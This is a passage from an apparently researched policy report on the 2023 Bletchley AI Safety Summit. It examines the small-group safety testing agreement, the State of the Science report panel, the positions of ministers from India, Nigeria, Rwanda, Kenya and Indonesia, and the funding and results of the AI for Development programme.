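He most likely conflated two documents. All 28 countries did agree in the Declaration that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and they put tools for safety testing on their future agenda. But the statement on responsibility is about what developers should do, and the Declaration gave Brazil no part in the testing plan.

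British ministers encouraged the confusion. In a statement to Parliament dated the same day as Cuéllar's article, they said that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed several measures, and listed the joint agreement on testing first. They referred to "participating countries" only further down. Someone who read just the opening could easily believe that everyone at Bletchley had joined the testing agreement.

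*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, is also slightly inaccurate, in the opposite direction. It describes a deal between a "western subset" of the governments and American technology companies, but the subset included Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and one of the companies, Mistral, is French.

### For and against a small group

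The argument for a small group starts with a government's power to put pressure on companies based in its own country, and perhaps to require them to cooperate. Rwanda, for example, couldn't have done this to OpenAI. The statement reflects this reasoning, since it brings together governments and those developing AI "within their countries".

Another reason is security, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can produce results useful to an attacker, and governments are more willing to share such results with close allies. Time was also short. According to the Chair's Summary, participants expected considerably more powerful models the following year. An agreement among 28 countries, including China, would probably have taken longer or required vaguer terms.

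These arguments justify keeping the group small, but they don't explain its membership very well. The ten industry participants all came from the United States, Britain and France, and none from the group's other seven countries, such as Italy and Australia. If hosting a developer were the only test, India would have had about as good a claim to a place as Italy. The group consisted of the G7 and the EU plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, and Sunak said that the agreement built partly on the G7's work on AI. Existing alliances and technical capacity probably counted for as much as having a developer at home.

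The case against the small group is that people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia would use the same models, in other languages and under different institutions. According to the Chair's Summary, participants discussed the need to test models when they are put to use as well as during development, because some risks depend on the setting. Testers in London or Washington might miss a danger that would be obvious to an official in Jakarta.

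The small group also planned to write shared standards, which other countries might later have to accept or work around. The Blavatnik commentary mentions legitimate concerns about great powers and very rich companies dominating and excluding others. The Lowy Institute asked how global the testing would be and what would happen with China and Chinese companies. This is somewhat awkward for Britain, whose own summary reports that many participants agreed on the need to "look beyond traditional groupings".

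The case for a small group is strong for running sensitive tests, where access and secrecy matter, but much weaker for setting standards and sharing results. Britain could have invited governments such as India's or Kenya's to help choose what to test for without showing them anything secret. The statement leaves governments free to protect their citizens from models used in their countries. To do that well, they would need to know what the tests had found, but under the promise to share results, the countries that hold them judge what is safe and appropriate to pass on.

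### The State of the Science report

As the summit's third outcome, the eight governments and the other countries represented agreed to support an international report on what frontier AI could do and what risks it posed. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), dated 2 November, records the agreement. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, to chair the report. A group of academics would write it, with advice from a panel of experts nominated by governments.

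Its scope was deliberately narrow. The writers would summarise existing research on frontier AI rather than do their own, and would make no recommendations on policy or regulation, so they could not, for example, advise rich countries to pay for computing power in poor ones. The detailed rules, published in February 2024 as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), were slightly broader because they also required the writers to consider relevant socio-economic evidence.

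On the UN's climate science panel, the model for this arrangement, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so each can hold out for different wording. Governments could not do this with Bengio's report. He chose the writers and made the final decisions on the scope and text after hearing from the expert panel.

The panel was to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio would decide. Any member who disagreed with the near-final version could have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Rwanda's nominee had the same formal rights as every other member, including the American and Chinese nominees, and no member had a veto.

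All eight governments nominated someone. The panel's membership page, also titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gives these names:

| Government | Nominee | Post |
|---|---|---|
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Professor, Indian Institute of Technology, Madras |
| Brazil | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | Professor, University of São Paulo |
| Chile | Raquel Pezoa Rivera | Academic, Federico Santa María Technical University |
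| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Deputy director of ICT at the communications ministry |
| Nigeria | Olubunmi Ajala | Technical adviser to the communications minister |
| Rwanda | Crystal Rugege | Managing director, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
| Indonesia | Hammam Riza | President of KORIKA, an AI organisation |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Founder and head of CirroLytix, a technology company |

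Only the Kenyan and Nigerian nominees worked in a ministry or a minister's office. The others came mostly from universities and other organisations, so their comments on a draft might not reflect official policy.

The 2 November statement commissioning the report lists Mexico among the countries represented, but the Declaration does not. Mexico may have sent someone only for the second day, or the list may be wrong. If a Mexican official attended, three Latin American governments took part rather than two.

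The membership page describes the panel's countries as "the 30 nations that were invited" to the summit. They are the 28 in the Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand. If that description is literally true, Britain never invited South Africa, Argentina or Egypt, which its answers to MPs had left unclear. The rules published the same day describe the countries as those "present" at Bletchley, but New Zealand was not there, so "invited" is probably more accurate.

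According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, these countries stayed connected to the report, now called the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 panel still draws on the countries that took part in 2023.

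## What India's minister said

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, spoke in the opening plenary at Bletchley on 1 November 2023. He had earlier posted on X that he wanted to discuss how AI could "transform lives of citizens" and boost the digital economy while keeping India's internet users safe, according to Business Standard's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar to bring India's perspective to UK's AI Safety Summit*.

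There seems to be no published transcript of the speech, but three Indian news agencies reported it at length. Their reports mostly agree but differ on one important line. In the Press Trust of India's report, published in Daily Excelsior as *Must avert toxicity of social media for AI to represent goodness*, Chandrasekhar calls for "greater accountability of platforms on the issue of user harm". In ANI's report, published in ThePrint as *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he wants greater accountability "of those who use the platform", which would shift the responsibility to users. The third agency's report, published in DT Next as *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023), is from IANS and agrees with the Press Trust's. Chandrasekhar also spoke of accountability for platforms the next day, so ANI probably misheard him.

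### From opportunity to accountability

Chandrasekhar based his argument on economic growth, describing AI as a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy, apparently meaning that it would speed up growth already under way. His figures, reported in ThePrint's *India rapidly digitised its economy in last eight years*, were that the digital economy had grown from about 4.5 to about 11 per cent of GDP and was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of the economy. The government was aiming for 20 per cent of GDP by 2025-26.

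These figures cover everything digital, so they don't show how much AI contributed. But they help explain the minister's priorities. He called digital technology "real bread and butter" for India, and a government that sees it that way has a lot to lose from rules that slow it down.

He nevertheless argued for rules because he did not want governments to repeat with AI what they had done with social media. He said that over the previous 10 to 15 years they had allowed "innovation to get ahead of regulation" and had ended up with toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation of the internet.

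This is a fair challenge to Sunak, who had argued the week before against rushing to regulate. Waiting has drawbacks too. By the time governments understood what social media platforms were doing, billions of people were using them and the companies behind them had become very powerful. But the example doesn't prove that early rules would have worked, since legislators in 2008 might well have regulated the wrong things.

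The comparison works best for harms that resemble those of social media, such as deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI), which spread through the same platforms. But the case for regulating early also applies to the dangers Britain had in mind, and it is even stronger for engineered pathogens because nobody could undo the damage. The agencies don't report Chandrasekhar extending the argument to these dangers.

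He proposed a "new regime, a new framework" that would make platforms and innovators accountable "under the law" to the people who use their products. He wanted it to cover the whole internet as well as AI, and therefore far more companies than the few frontier developers at the summit.

In another respect his remedy was narrower than Britain's concerns. "User harm" clearly covers someone whom a chatbot misleads or a deepfake defrauds, but it may not cover people who have never used the product, such as hospital patients caught up in a cyber attack. Legal accountability also tends to work after the harm, by punishing a company or making it pay. That may make companies careful about ordinary harms, but no company could compensate people for a pandemic. Britain's proposal to test models before release suits such dangers better.

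In the reported passages, Chandrasekhar doesn't mention penalties, a regulator or any particular duty for AI companies. He also doesn't say who would be responsible when one company builds a model and another puts it into a product. He was setting out a principle, and most of the difficult choices would come in turning it into law.

### A coalition of nations

Chandrasekhar also argued that the future of technology should be in the hands of "a coalition of nations rather than just one country or two countries", a view he said Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had long held. He added that the institutions that regulate technology should be "less episodic" and have a clearer long-term strategy.

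He didn't name the one or two countries. The United States and China are the obvious candidates, but his remark would also fit Britain and the United States, which had both just announced institutes to test AI models. His phrase "less episodic" may have been a mild criticism of governing AI through occasional summits, though he also called international meetings like this one extremely important.

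The record doesn't really support reading the remark as a plea for the Global South. According to OpenGov Asia (2023), when Chandrasekhar met Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, he said that countries must agree on the dos and don'ts of AI "among democratic nations". A coalition of democracies would have left out China, which was at Bletchley and had accepted the Declaration. So Chandrasekhar wanted more than two countries to write the rules, but perhaps fewer than the 28 at the summit.

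His one recorded reference to the Global South comes from a meeting with Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister. He said the world had increasingly recognised the technological potential of India and the Global South since the G20 summit in Delhi that September. He was promoting India's strengths rather than asking for help. No account of his two days at Bletchley reports that he asked for computing power, money or training for poorer countries, although he could have done so in a closed session.

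### "AI for good"

In the same speech Chandrasekhar objected to the phrase "AI for good", which governments and companies often use for AI projects in areas such as health and education. He said it was "something I don't understand" and asked, "Is there an AI for bad?" ThePrint reports that he then said the future of technology "must always be for the good".

He seems to have objected to the phrase because it makes good AI a special category, as if other AI had no need to benefit anyone. He thought all technology should serve the progress and prosperity of people in every country, which is a view about how people should use AI, not about how dangerous it is. He can't have meant the question as a denial that AI can do harm, because he had also warned the audience about the toxicity and weaponisation of social media.

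His objection was also a minor one about wording. The next day he said that like-minded countries agreed on "using AI for the greater good", which is hard to distinguish from the phrase he had rejected. The UK government's summary of a session he attended that day ends with a call for all parts of the world to realise the potential of "AI for Good".

### Firmer than Britain, about different harms

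Chandrasekhar wanted more legal accountability for AI than Britain was offering. Quartz reported that Britain had no plans for specific legislation on AI, and Michelle Donelan told AFP that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation", according to The Jordan Times. Back in Delhi on 3 November, Chandrasekhar told reporters that governments would have "the global framework in place" by the next summit, in South Korea, according to The Morung Express' *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* (2023).

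Britain had already legislated on the harms Chandrasekhar mentioned most. Its Online Safety Act, which gives social media companies legal duties to protect their users, had become law a week before the summit. The British and Indian governments therefore differed mainly over whether AI needed similar legislation yet. Neither country had a dedicated AI law.

In the same remarks to reporters, he also said India had argued at Bletchley against demonising technology so much that "we regulate it out of existence". The agencies' reports of his plenary speech don't contain this line, so he may have said it in a closed session or been summing up India's position afterwards. It is compatible with his view that innovation must not get ahead of regulation, but the two views together would allow many different policies. He gave no example of a rule that would go too far, or of an AI product that should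 wait until there was a rule for it.

The harms Chandrasekhar named in his speech were toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, all familiar from the internet. Britain was chiefly worried about mass harm from frontier models. These concerns overlap somewhat, since "weaponisation" could include hostile uses of AI and the Declaration lists disinformation among its particular concerns. But Chandrasekhar took no position in the speech on whether humans might lose control of AI.

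### The misuse roundtable and the second day

ThePrint's *UK hosts world's first AI safety summit, calls for global tie-ups*, a preview from ANI, said Chandrasekhar would take part in the first day's roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI, including its implications for biological and cyber security.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired that discussion. According to the UK government's summary, the group concluded that models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, made it slightly easier for less skilled attackers to carry out cyber attacks or design biological and chemical weapons. It expected the danger to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain. The group also thought governments needed to act alongside the companies, which had only begun to put safeguards on their models.

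The point about government action resembles Chandrasekhar's argument in the plenary, but nothing links it to him. The British summary names only the chair, and Indian accounts of the summit describe Chandrasekhar's speech and his second day but not what he did at the roundtable. There is no confirmation that he spoke there or even attended.

The second day is better documented. IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, reports that India's minister took part in two ministerial sessions on future collaboration, one on risks and the other on opportunities. Donelan chaired the session on risks and co-chaired the one on opportunities with James Cleverly, the foreign secretary. India's minister was therefore in Donelan's sessions on the day that a smaller group, without India, agreed the Safety Testing statement. Abhishek Singh, who headed India's National e-Governance Division, was also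 at the summit.

IndiaAI says only that Chandrasekhar used the first session to discuss the importance of "a shared understanding of the risks of Frontier AI" and of future collaboration. This is the nearest any account comes to showing him discussing frontier risks, but it closely follows the session's official description and doesn't include an argument.

ANI had expected Chandrasekhar to speak about disinformation and election security. The UK government's summary records that "some ministers" were worried about the effect of deepfakes on coming elections, many of them in 2024. India was due to hold a general election in spring 2024, and OpenGov Asia describes deepfakes and disinformation as a significant concern in a country with 800 million people online. Chandrasekhar may well have been one of those ministers, but the summary doesn't name them.

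In the session on opportunities, he talked about how AI could improve public services. He also met separately with ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He and Viscount Camrose, Britain's AI minister, discussed user harm and promised to work together for "tangible progress" in the following months. IndiaAI doesn't mention a meeting with any of the other seven governments that this report covers, though its list may be incomplete.

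### Digital public infrastructure

There seems to be no record that Chandrasekhar mentioned digital public infrastructure at Bletchley, although India is well known for promoting it. The term means shared, state-backed digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. He came closest to the subject when he spoke about public services, which can use AI with or without such infrastructure.

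India promoted digital public infrastructure that autumn mainly through the G20, which it chaired in 2023. At the Delhi summit in September, G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for building and governing these systems, and in November India launched an international repository of them.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls India's approach to regulation a "third way" between those of the United States and Europe, because it builds principles such as privacy into the technology instead of relying on rules about its use. At Bletchley, however, Chandrasekhar reportedly based his argument on legal accountability.

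### Did he doubt catastrophic risk?

Chandrasekhar didn't mention catastrophe in the plenary. He may not have believed in it, or he may have had other priorities. His comments to journalists in 2023 offer some evidence on this, though many were about jobs.

He was impatient with gloomy predictions. In July, NDTV reported that he called the idea that AI would take Indian jobs "nonsense, bakwas" ("bakwas" is Hindi for "nonsense"). He compared it with the 1999 fear that the Y2K computer bug would "wipe out the world", and complained about people who look at the worst case of any innovation. He was milder at a G20 meeting in Pune that year, where he accepted that generative AI was a disruption but told reporters not to "overreact" to fears about jobs, according to Metro Vaartha's *AI a disruption but don't overreact to fear narrative*.

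The minister's Y2K comparison suggests that he distrusts alarming forecasts in general, which might well include forecasts of human extinction. But he was answering a question about employment, and many people who think mass unemployment is unlikely still worry about AI-assisted weapons.

His comments on the technology are more relevant. In July he described generative AI as task-focused, and in December ANI reported him saying that AI in its current form couldn't handle situations that need logic and reasoning. A system that can't reason is unlikely to outwit people trying to switch it off, so anyone who held this view in 2023 had grounds to think loss of control was not imminent. That view has much less bearing on misuse, where a human attacker can do the reasoning. Since he was talking about AI "in its current form", he also left open what later systems might do.

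His interviews closer to the summit were about user safety and misinformation. NDTV titled its 31 October interview *Need To Focus On User Safety* (2023). In an undated NDTV interview, *AI Is Kinetic Energy, But There Are Risks*, he called AI a force for good but warned that it could take misinformation to another level. He said the government's tentative position was that AI innovation was fine as long as it did no harm.

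The minister's warning against demonising technology, which Mint used as a headline, is ambiguous (*Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*, Das, 2023). In the fullest version of the warning, he objected to excessive regulation and didn't mention extinction, though he may have been thinking of the talk about extinction that was widely reported that week.

India, represented by its minister Chandrasekhar, accepted the Declaration's sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to The Hitavada's *Sunak hails Bletchley Declaration to tackle risks from AI; India endorses pact* (2023). This is weak evidence of his own opinion, since officials had settled the text before the summit, but he doesn't seem to have distanced himself from it afterwards.

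The minister was probably sceptical about the more extreme predictions, but he isn't known to have denied during this period that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is safer to say that he didn't discuss the question in public than that India rejected the British view of the risk.

### The Global Partnership on AI

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar also promoted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), in which India had a leading role. GPAI grew out of a 2018 G7 initiative and began work in 2020, with India as a founding member. Lele and Pradhan (2026) describe it as a "project-oriented coalition" meant to turn ideas about AI into policy. According to TICE News (2023), it brings together governments and other organisations to guide the responsible use of AI, with attention to human rights, inclusion, innovation and economic growth.

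India chaired the partnership's council and was due to host its annual summit in Delhi from 12 to 14 December 2023. On the second day at Bletchley, Chandrasekhar invited all nations to this summit and to an Indian AI summit planned for the same month. On his return, he told reporters that the Delhi meeting would continue the discussion of AI's risks before governments reached a global framework in South Korea. According to Das, he also said the meeting would build on the Declaration and on the points about global regulation he had made in Britain.

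This gave India an unusual position among the eight governments, most of which were not members of GPAI. Britain had left problems such as bias and misinformation to forums including GPAI. India could set part of GPAI's agenda and invite others to Delhi more than two years before it hosted a summit in the Bletchley series.

But GPAI could only partly do what Chandrasekhar wanted. It could run projects and publish recommendations, but it had no power to make platforms legally accountable. In late 2023 its members were 28 countries and the European Union, according to The Morung Express. Governments outside the partnership could attend the Delhi meeting at his invitation, but that didn't make them members.

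## What the ministers of Nigeria, Rwanda and Kenya said

The three African governments at Bletchley left a much thinner record than India did. Their record consists of two sentences from a speech by Nigeria's minister, some notes by a Nigerian participant, and written quotations from all three ministers in a British press release about aid. The press release is the only source for Rwanda and Kenya.

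The ministers' quotations come from a UK government announcement of money for AI in Africa, issued on 1 November. Ministers quoted in such announcements normally welcome the money and mention what they hope to do with it. They are unlikely to discuss loss of control over AI or criticise the summit's agenda there, so the absence of those subjects is no evidence that the ministers ignored them in the sessions.

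### Nigeria: Tijani's speech

Bosun Tijani, minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, represented Nigeria, as Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety* (2023) confirmed during the summit. Condia quotes two sentences from his speech, in which he called AI a historic opportunity to "create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence for global development" and cautioned that "we must remain conscious" of the need for "safe ethical and inclusive development".

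When he spoke of access to intelligence, Tijani presumably meant that AI could make expertise cheap and available almost anywhere, which would matter a great deal in a country short of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers. He wanted more of that access and treated safety as a condition on it, whereas Sunak had started from the dangers. Tijani didn't explain in the quoted passage what he meant by "safe", which could cover anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an engineered pathogen.

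"Inclusive" is easier to interpret because Nigeria had a policy on it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria, UK, China in global effort to avoid catastrophic AI harm* describes a draft plan that Tijani released for his ministry in October 2023. He wanted Nigeria to lead the world in making AI datasets more inclusive and to become one of the top ten places for training models and for AI talent. He also hoped AI would create about 50,000 jobs by 2030. The same month, the government launched a research scheme offering grants to 45 startups and researchers, but the national AI strategy he had promised in August did not exist yet.

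Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji of Rise Networks, who was also at the summit, paraphrases Tijani in her notes. She writes that he talked about making AI part of national development strategies and said African countries needed the right infrastructure and policies for AI to grow. By her account, he also described Nigeria as a nation of innovators and entrepreneurs and thanked Britain for including it in the aid programme.

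Her notes are useful but not a transcript. They combine her own observations with other people's comments, and some of what she attributes to Tijani also appears in his statements elsewhere. Condia quotes the phrase about innovators and entrepreneurs in its account of the October research scheme, and the thanks she reports closely match a statement from his ministry. He may have repeated both at Bletchley, or she may have filled in her notes from published material. The point about infrastructure has no such overlap, so it is the more valuable part of her account.

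She went further than Tijani on open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for anyone to download and adapt. In an exchange on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with her that such models were "particularly crucial for developing countries". If Nigeria benefits from AI mainly through wide access, limits on publishing models could harm it. But published models are also harder to keep from someone planning an attack, so wide access can conflict with preventing misuse. Neither Condia nor Akerele-Ogunsiji reports Tijani's view on this.

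### Nigeria: the press release

Nigerian newspapers mostly carried a different quotation, from the British press release. Tijani called AI "an unprecedented opportunity to appropriate knowledge more quickly", by which he seems to have meant acquiring knowledge and applying it to social and economic problems. He said policymakers had a duty to make sure that Nigeria took part in creating value from AI, and that the country needed to work with "long-standing allies to deepen our capacity and knowledge".

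TheCable's *Nigeria joins $100 million global partnership to leverage AI for development* reports a statement from Tijani's ministry and introduces nearly the same words with "Speaking at the summit". Tijani could also have said them aloud, but officials had probably collected the quotations beforehand. The Independent reported the pledge at 12:01 a.m. on 1 November, hours before the summit opened (Lloyd (2023), *UK pledges £38 million for AI projects including labs in Africa*).

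Tijani had supplied the quotation for an announcement about aid, but it also appeared in coverage of the Declaration. Daily Trust's *Bletchley Declaration*, based partly on a statement from the British Deputy High Commission in Nigeria, prints it below the Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm, and Arise News' *28 countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* also includes it. Readers could easily take it for his response to that warning, but given its origin, it shouldn't count as evidence that he answered talk of catastrophe by changing the subject to growth.

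### Rwanda: Ingabire's two statements

Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT and innovation, was at Bletchley, but there seems to be no published account of anything she said in the sessions. Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes contain no remarks by her.

In her written statement in the press release, she argued that Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because of "a lack of local production and value addition capacity". She wrote that the new partnership would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers" of AI. Rwanda wanted to be the continent's "proof of concept hub", a place where people try out an idea before taking it to larger markets.

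Cheap AI advice everywhere in Nigeria would satisfy the hope Tijani expressed in his speech, even if every model came from California. Ingabire was asking for more than access, because a country that only imports a technology gets few of the jobs and little say in how it works.

Producing AI in Rwanda probably meant adapting existing models, collecting local data and building applications. She can hardly have meant building frontier models, because, according to Condia, the country had set aside about $76.5 million for its whole AI policy over five years, and a single leading model already cost tens of millions of pounds. Rwandans would still depend on foreign companies for the most capable systems and on foreign governments to test them.

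Condia's article on the Declaration also quotes Ingabire as saying that Rwanda is becoming Africa's leading place for "experimenting with and developing trustworthy AI technologies". She was talking about the national AI policy of April 2023 rather than the summit. The policy covers AI literacy, infrastructure, data, the use of AI by government and business, and ethics. Rwanda had some grounds for the ambition, since that year it hosted the first African meeting of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and the AI company InstaDeep had picked the country for its African research hub.

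Both statements present Rwanda as a testing ground, but only the one about the policy uses the word "trustworthy", and the press release contains nothing from her about risk. In February 2026, when a moderator in New Delhi asked her about Bletchley's original aims, she said that a global compact on AI was possible if it reflected different contexts, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. That later remark doesn't show what she thought about risk in 2023.

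### Kenya: Owalo's statement and Thigo's presence

There seems to be no record of anyone speaking for Kenya at Bletchley. The country's only statement from those two days is the press release's quotation from Eliud Owalo (spelled "Owallo" there), cabinet secretary for information and communications. He expected the coalition of donors to open up opportunities and leave "the risks preparedness broadened", apparently meaning that countries would be better prepared for AI's risks. He also said the partnership would ensure that developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution".

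Of the three ministers in the release, only Owalo mentions risk. He doesn't say which risks, and he suggests that aid could help with preparing for them.

Philip Thigo is more likely than Owalo to have been present. CIO Africa's *Amb. Philip Thigo named in Apolitical’s 2025 Global AI Governance Leaders* reports that he joined the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI in October 2023. Akerele-Ogunsiji doesn't report anything he said. If he spoke, he may have done so as a member of the UN body, whose members served in a personal capacity. In that case, his words would be weak evidence of Kenyan policy.

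Philip Thigo was still only a government adviser at the time of Bletchley, but later biographies add to the confusion by describing roles he took on afterwards. *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025), a profile published by the UN's Economic and Social Council, gives his title as Kenya's special envoy on technology. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that he also represented Kenya when it joined an international network of AI safety institutes.

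Kenya had no AI strategy and relied on existing laws, mainly its Data Protection Act of 2019. A few months before the summit, the government stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to identify them, from signing up new users while it investigated privacy and security concerns. (Condia calls Worldcoin an OpenAI project, but the link is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it.) Condia presents Kenya's signature on the Declaration as a renewed commitment to dealing with such risks. That is a reasonable guess about the government's priorities, but Condia doesn't quote a Kenyan official to support it.

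### Who paid for AI for Development

All three ministers welcomed the AI for Development partnership, which Britain and its partners put at £80 million over five years. Reports of $100 million refer to the same money. The UK government gave only its own share in its press release. Nyasa Times' *UK unifies the globe to accelerate AI development in world’s poorest countries* lists more of the funders' shares, based on a longer version of the British statement published in Malawi. The Canadian funder, the International Development Research Centre, published different figures for its own share (IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023)).

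| Funder | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £38 million | UK government |
| Gates Foundation | £24.7 million ($30 million) | Nyasa Times |
| Canada | £20.5 million ($25 million) | Nyasa Times |
| Canada, by its own account | C$11.2 million, between £6 million and £7 million | IDRC |
| United States | No sum published | UK government; Nyasa Times |

The contributions reported in Nyasa Times add up to about £83 million without any American money. The United States was a partner in the announcement through its aid agency, USAID, but the headline figure doesn't seem to depend on a US contribution. Lloyd named only Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation as funders.

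The two Canadian figures may measure different things. IDRC said its C$11.2 million would bring its total spending on AI in the Global South to more than C$45 million. The other C$34 million or so was worth about £20 million at the time, very close to the figure in Nyasa Times. Britain may therefore have counted money that Canada had already committed, though none of the funders has confirmed this.

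Some of the rest wasn't new either. The Gates Foundation had announced its $30 million in Dakar in October. According to the programme's published timeline, AI4D, as it is usually known, continued work that IDRC and Sweden's aid agency had begun in 2020 with C$20 million, and the 2023 launch merged several earlier Canadian schemes into it.

Britain set out what the money was for in unusually concrete terms. The programme would:

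- create or expand at least eight AI research labs at African universities;
- help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI;
- make five or more African countries influential in the worldwide discussion of AI;
- bring the benefits of AI to 700 million people who speak 46 African languages.

It would also pay for postgraduate training, and for models built with African data, skills and computing power. Nigeria was to get research training and datasets, and Kenya was to get help expanding new products. The longer statement in Nyasa Times also lists Rwanda for this help, but the version on the British government's website does not.

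### What the programme has delivered

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) started its part of the programme in April 2024 and published an annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), a year later. By then the British budget had grown to £53 million, after Britain and Canada agreed to extend the work to Asia, and IDRC was adding £10.6 million. FCDO had paid out £6.46 million, about 12 per cent of its budget, with four of the five years left.

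FCDO counted 12 labs in 11 African countries among the programme's main achievements, but the labs in Nigeria and Ethiopia were still "soon to be established" and Canada alone was funding those in Mali and Burkina Faso. The other eight, including one in Kenya and one in Rwanda, were operating with British support. Britain had promised at least eight, so it met this target within a year, partly by expanding existing labs.

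Researchers funded by the programme also helped draft national AI strategies in six countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, and one for the African Union. This is good progress towards the promise on regulation, although a strategy is not a set of rules. In Kenya, one of the programme's projects uses virtual signers to turn spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language. In Nigeria, researchers worked with women farmers on a system for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper.

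Other results were small. The programme had reached 1,100 people, all through projects from its earlier phase, and supported 19 graduate students. One of the six new datasets was on languages, though FCDO and the Gates Foundation had also agreed to put £8 million into an African languages hub. FCDO and IDRC had secured money from the Gates Foundation and USAID for a new computing project before the Trump administration dismantled USAID. The review gives no figure for the computing power African researchers had gained.

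FCDO gave the programme an A+, which means it moderately exceeded expectations. However, the department's own programme staff led the review, and many of the first-year targets measured activities such as events, publications and meetings with policymakers. FCDO had not set a target for how many countries' AI policies would improve, and did not expect a result on that until its review for 2026/27.

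The funders have since added to the programme. In September 2025 they announced an alliance in Cape Town to test whether AI projects in Africa and Asia work. Their partners include research groups such as J-PAL (2025), which specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty schemes. The UK government contributed £1 million of the £2.75 million. An Asian policy network followed in February 2026, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*.

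British aid was shrinking by then. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) reports that FCDO cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56 per cent from 2024/25 levels. The AI for Development programme is still due to run until March 2029, and nobody has withdrawn the targets for labs and regulation. But FCDO has allocated only £70 million over three years to its technology directorate, and Vota could not establish whether that sum has to cover the programme. If so, the programme would take up roughly half of it.

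### Capacity and the safety agenda

The partnership matches what the three ministers said they wanted. Ingabire asked for production in Africa, and the programme pays for African labs, training and data. Tijani spoke of infrastructure and capacity, and Owalo spoke of not being left behind. A defender of the summit could argue that Britain understood what poorer countries needed and funded work on a concern that the Declaration only "welcomed".

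The partnership was probably not a response to anything these ministers said at Bletchley. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had set out the plan at the UN on 18 September and scheduled the launch for the summit, as Computer Weekly reported the next day. African governments or researchers may well have asked for this kind of help earlier, and IDRC had been working with them for years. But there seems to be no published request from Nigeria, Rwanda or Kenya that led to the partnership.

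The programme, which Cleverly described as running "alongside the AI Safety Summit", does not seem to have changed what the summit was about. The British announcement promised some African countries influence in the worldwide discussion of AI, including on its use for the Sustainable Development Goals. But it offered them no role in deciding how to test frontier models, and a day later a smaller group of governments agreed on testing without them. A lab in Kigali that studies crop disease can't advise the Rwandan government on whether a new American model would help someone make a weapon.

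The aid had some bearing on safety. Good data in Hausa or Kinyarwanda can make a model less likely to give dangerous medical advice in those languages. A government with trained staff and workable rules is also better placed to deal with fraud, bias or a company that collects eye scans. The British agenda left these harms mostly to other forums, so the programme was useful for safety mainly in the areas where the summit did least.

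The partnership is more accurately described as aid added alongside an existing agenda. A larger sum might not have changed that, and the FCDO worried that too much money at once could overwhelm the few African institutions able to use it. A place in the testing discussions would have required very little from Britain by comparison. It is unknown whether Tijani, Ingabire or Owalo wanted one, and we can't infer it from their thanks for the labs and training.

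## What is recorded from the Philippines, Indonesia, Brazil and Chile

Of these four governments, only Indonesia seems to have published a substantial account of what its delegate said at Bletchley. The few known remarks by the Philippine minister come from a Nigerian participant's notes. No statement by a Brazilian or Chilean delegate is known, although both governments had signed a Latin American declaration on the ethics of AI the week before the summit.

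### Indonesia's requests

Nezar Patria, deputy minister of communication and informatics, led Indonesia's delegation. His ministry reported his remarks in the November 2023 issue of its Indonesian-language magazine, *Kominfo Next*. The state news agency, ANTARA, also covered him. It relied on written statements received in Jakarta, probably from the same ministry, so its reports don't independently confirm the magazine's.

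On the first day, according to ANTARA (2023), Patria warned that AI could pose several threats to humanity. His examples were faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money), copyright disputes, job losses and threats to privacy. They did not include extinction, which Sunak warned about. Patria asked that everyone who develops or uses AI take responsibility for its effects throughout its life, that countries have an inclusive global platform for discussing it regularly, and that nobody use it to do harm.

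The last request covers misuse in the British sense, since someone who designs a pathogen with a model is using AI to do harm. But it relies on good intentions, so a terrorist would ignore it. In the published accounts, Patria doesn't propose testing models or limiting who can use them.

*Kominfo Next* also paraphrases him as warning of critical threats from unpredictable advances in AI, which he linked to poor planning and a lack of good intentions. The magazine doesn't say whether he attended the British roundtable on that subject, and its article mixes his summit remarks with others he made that month.

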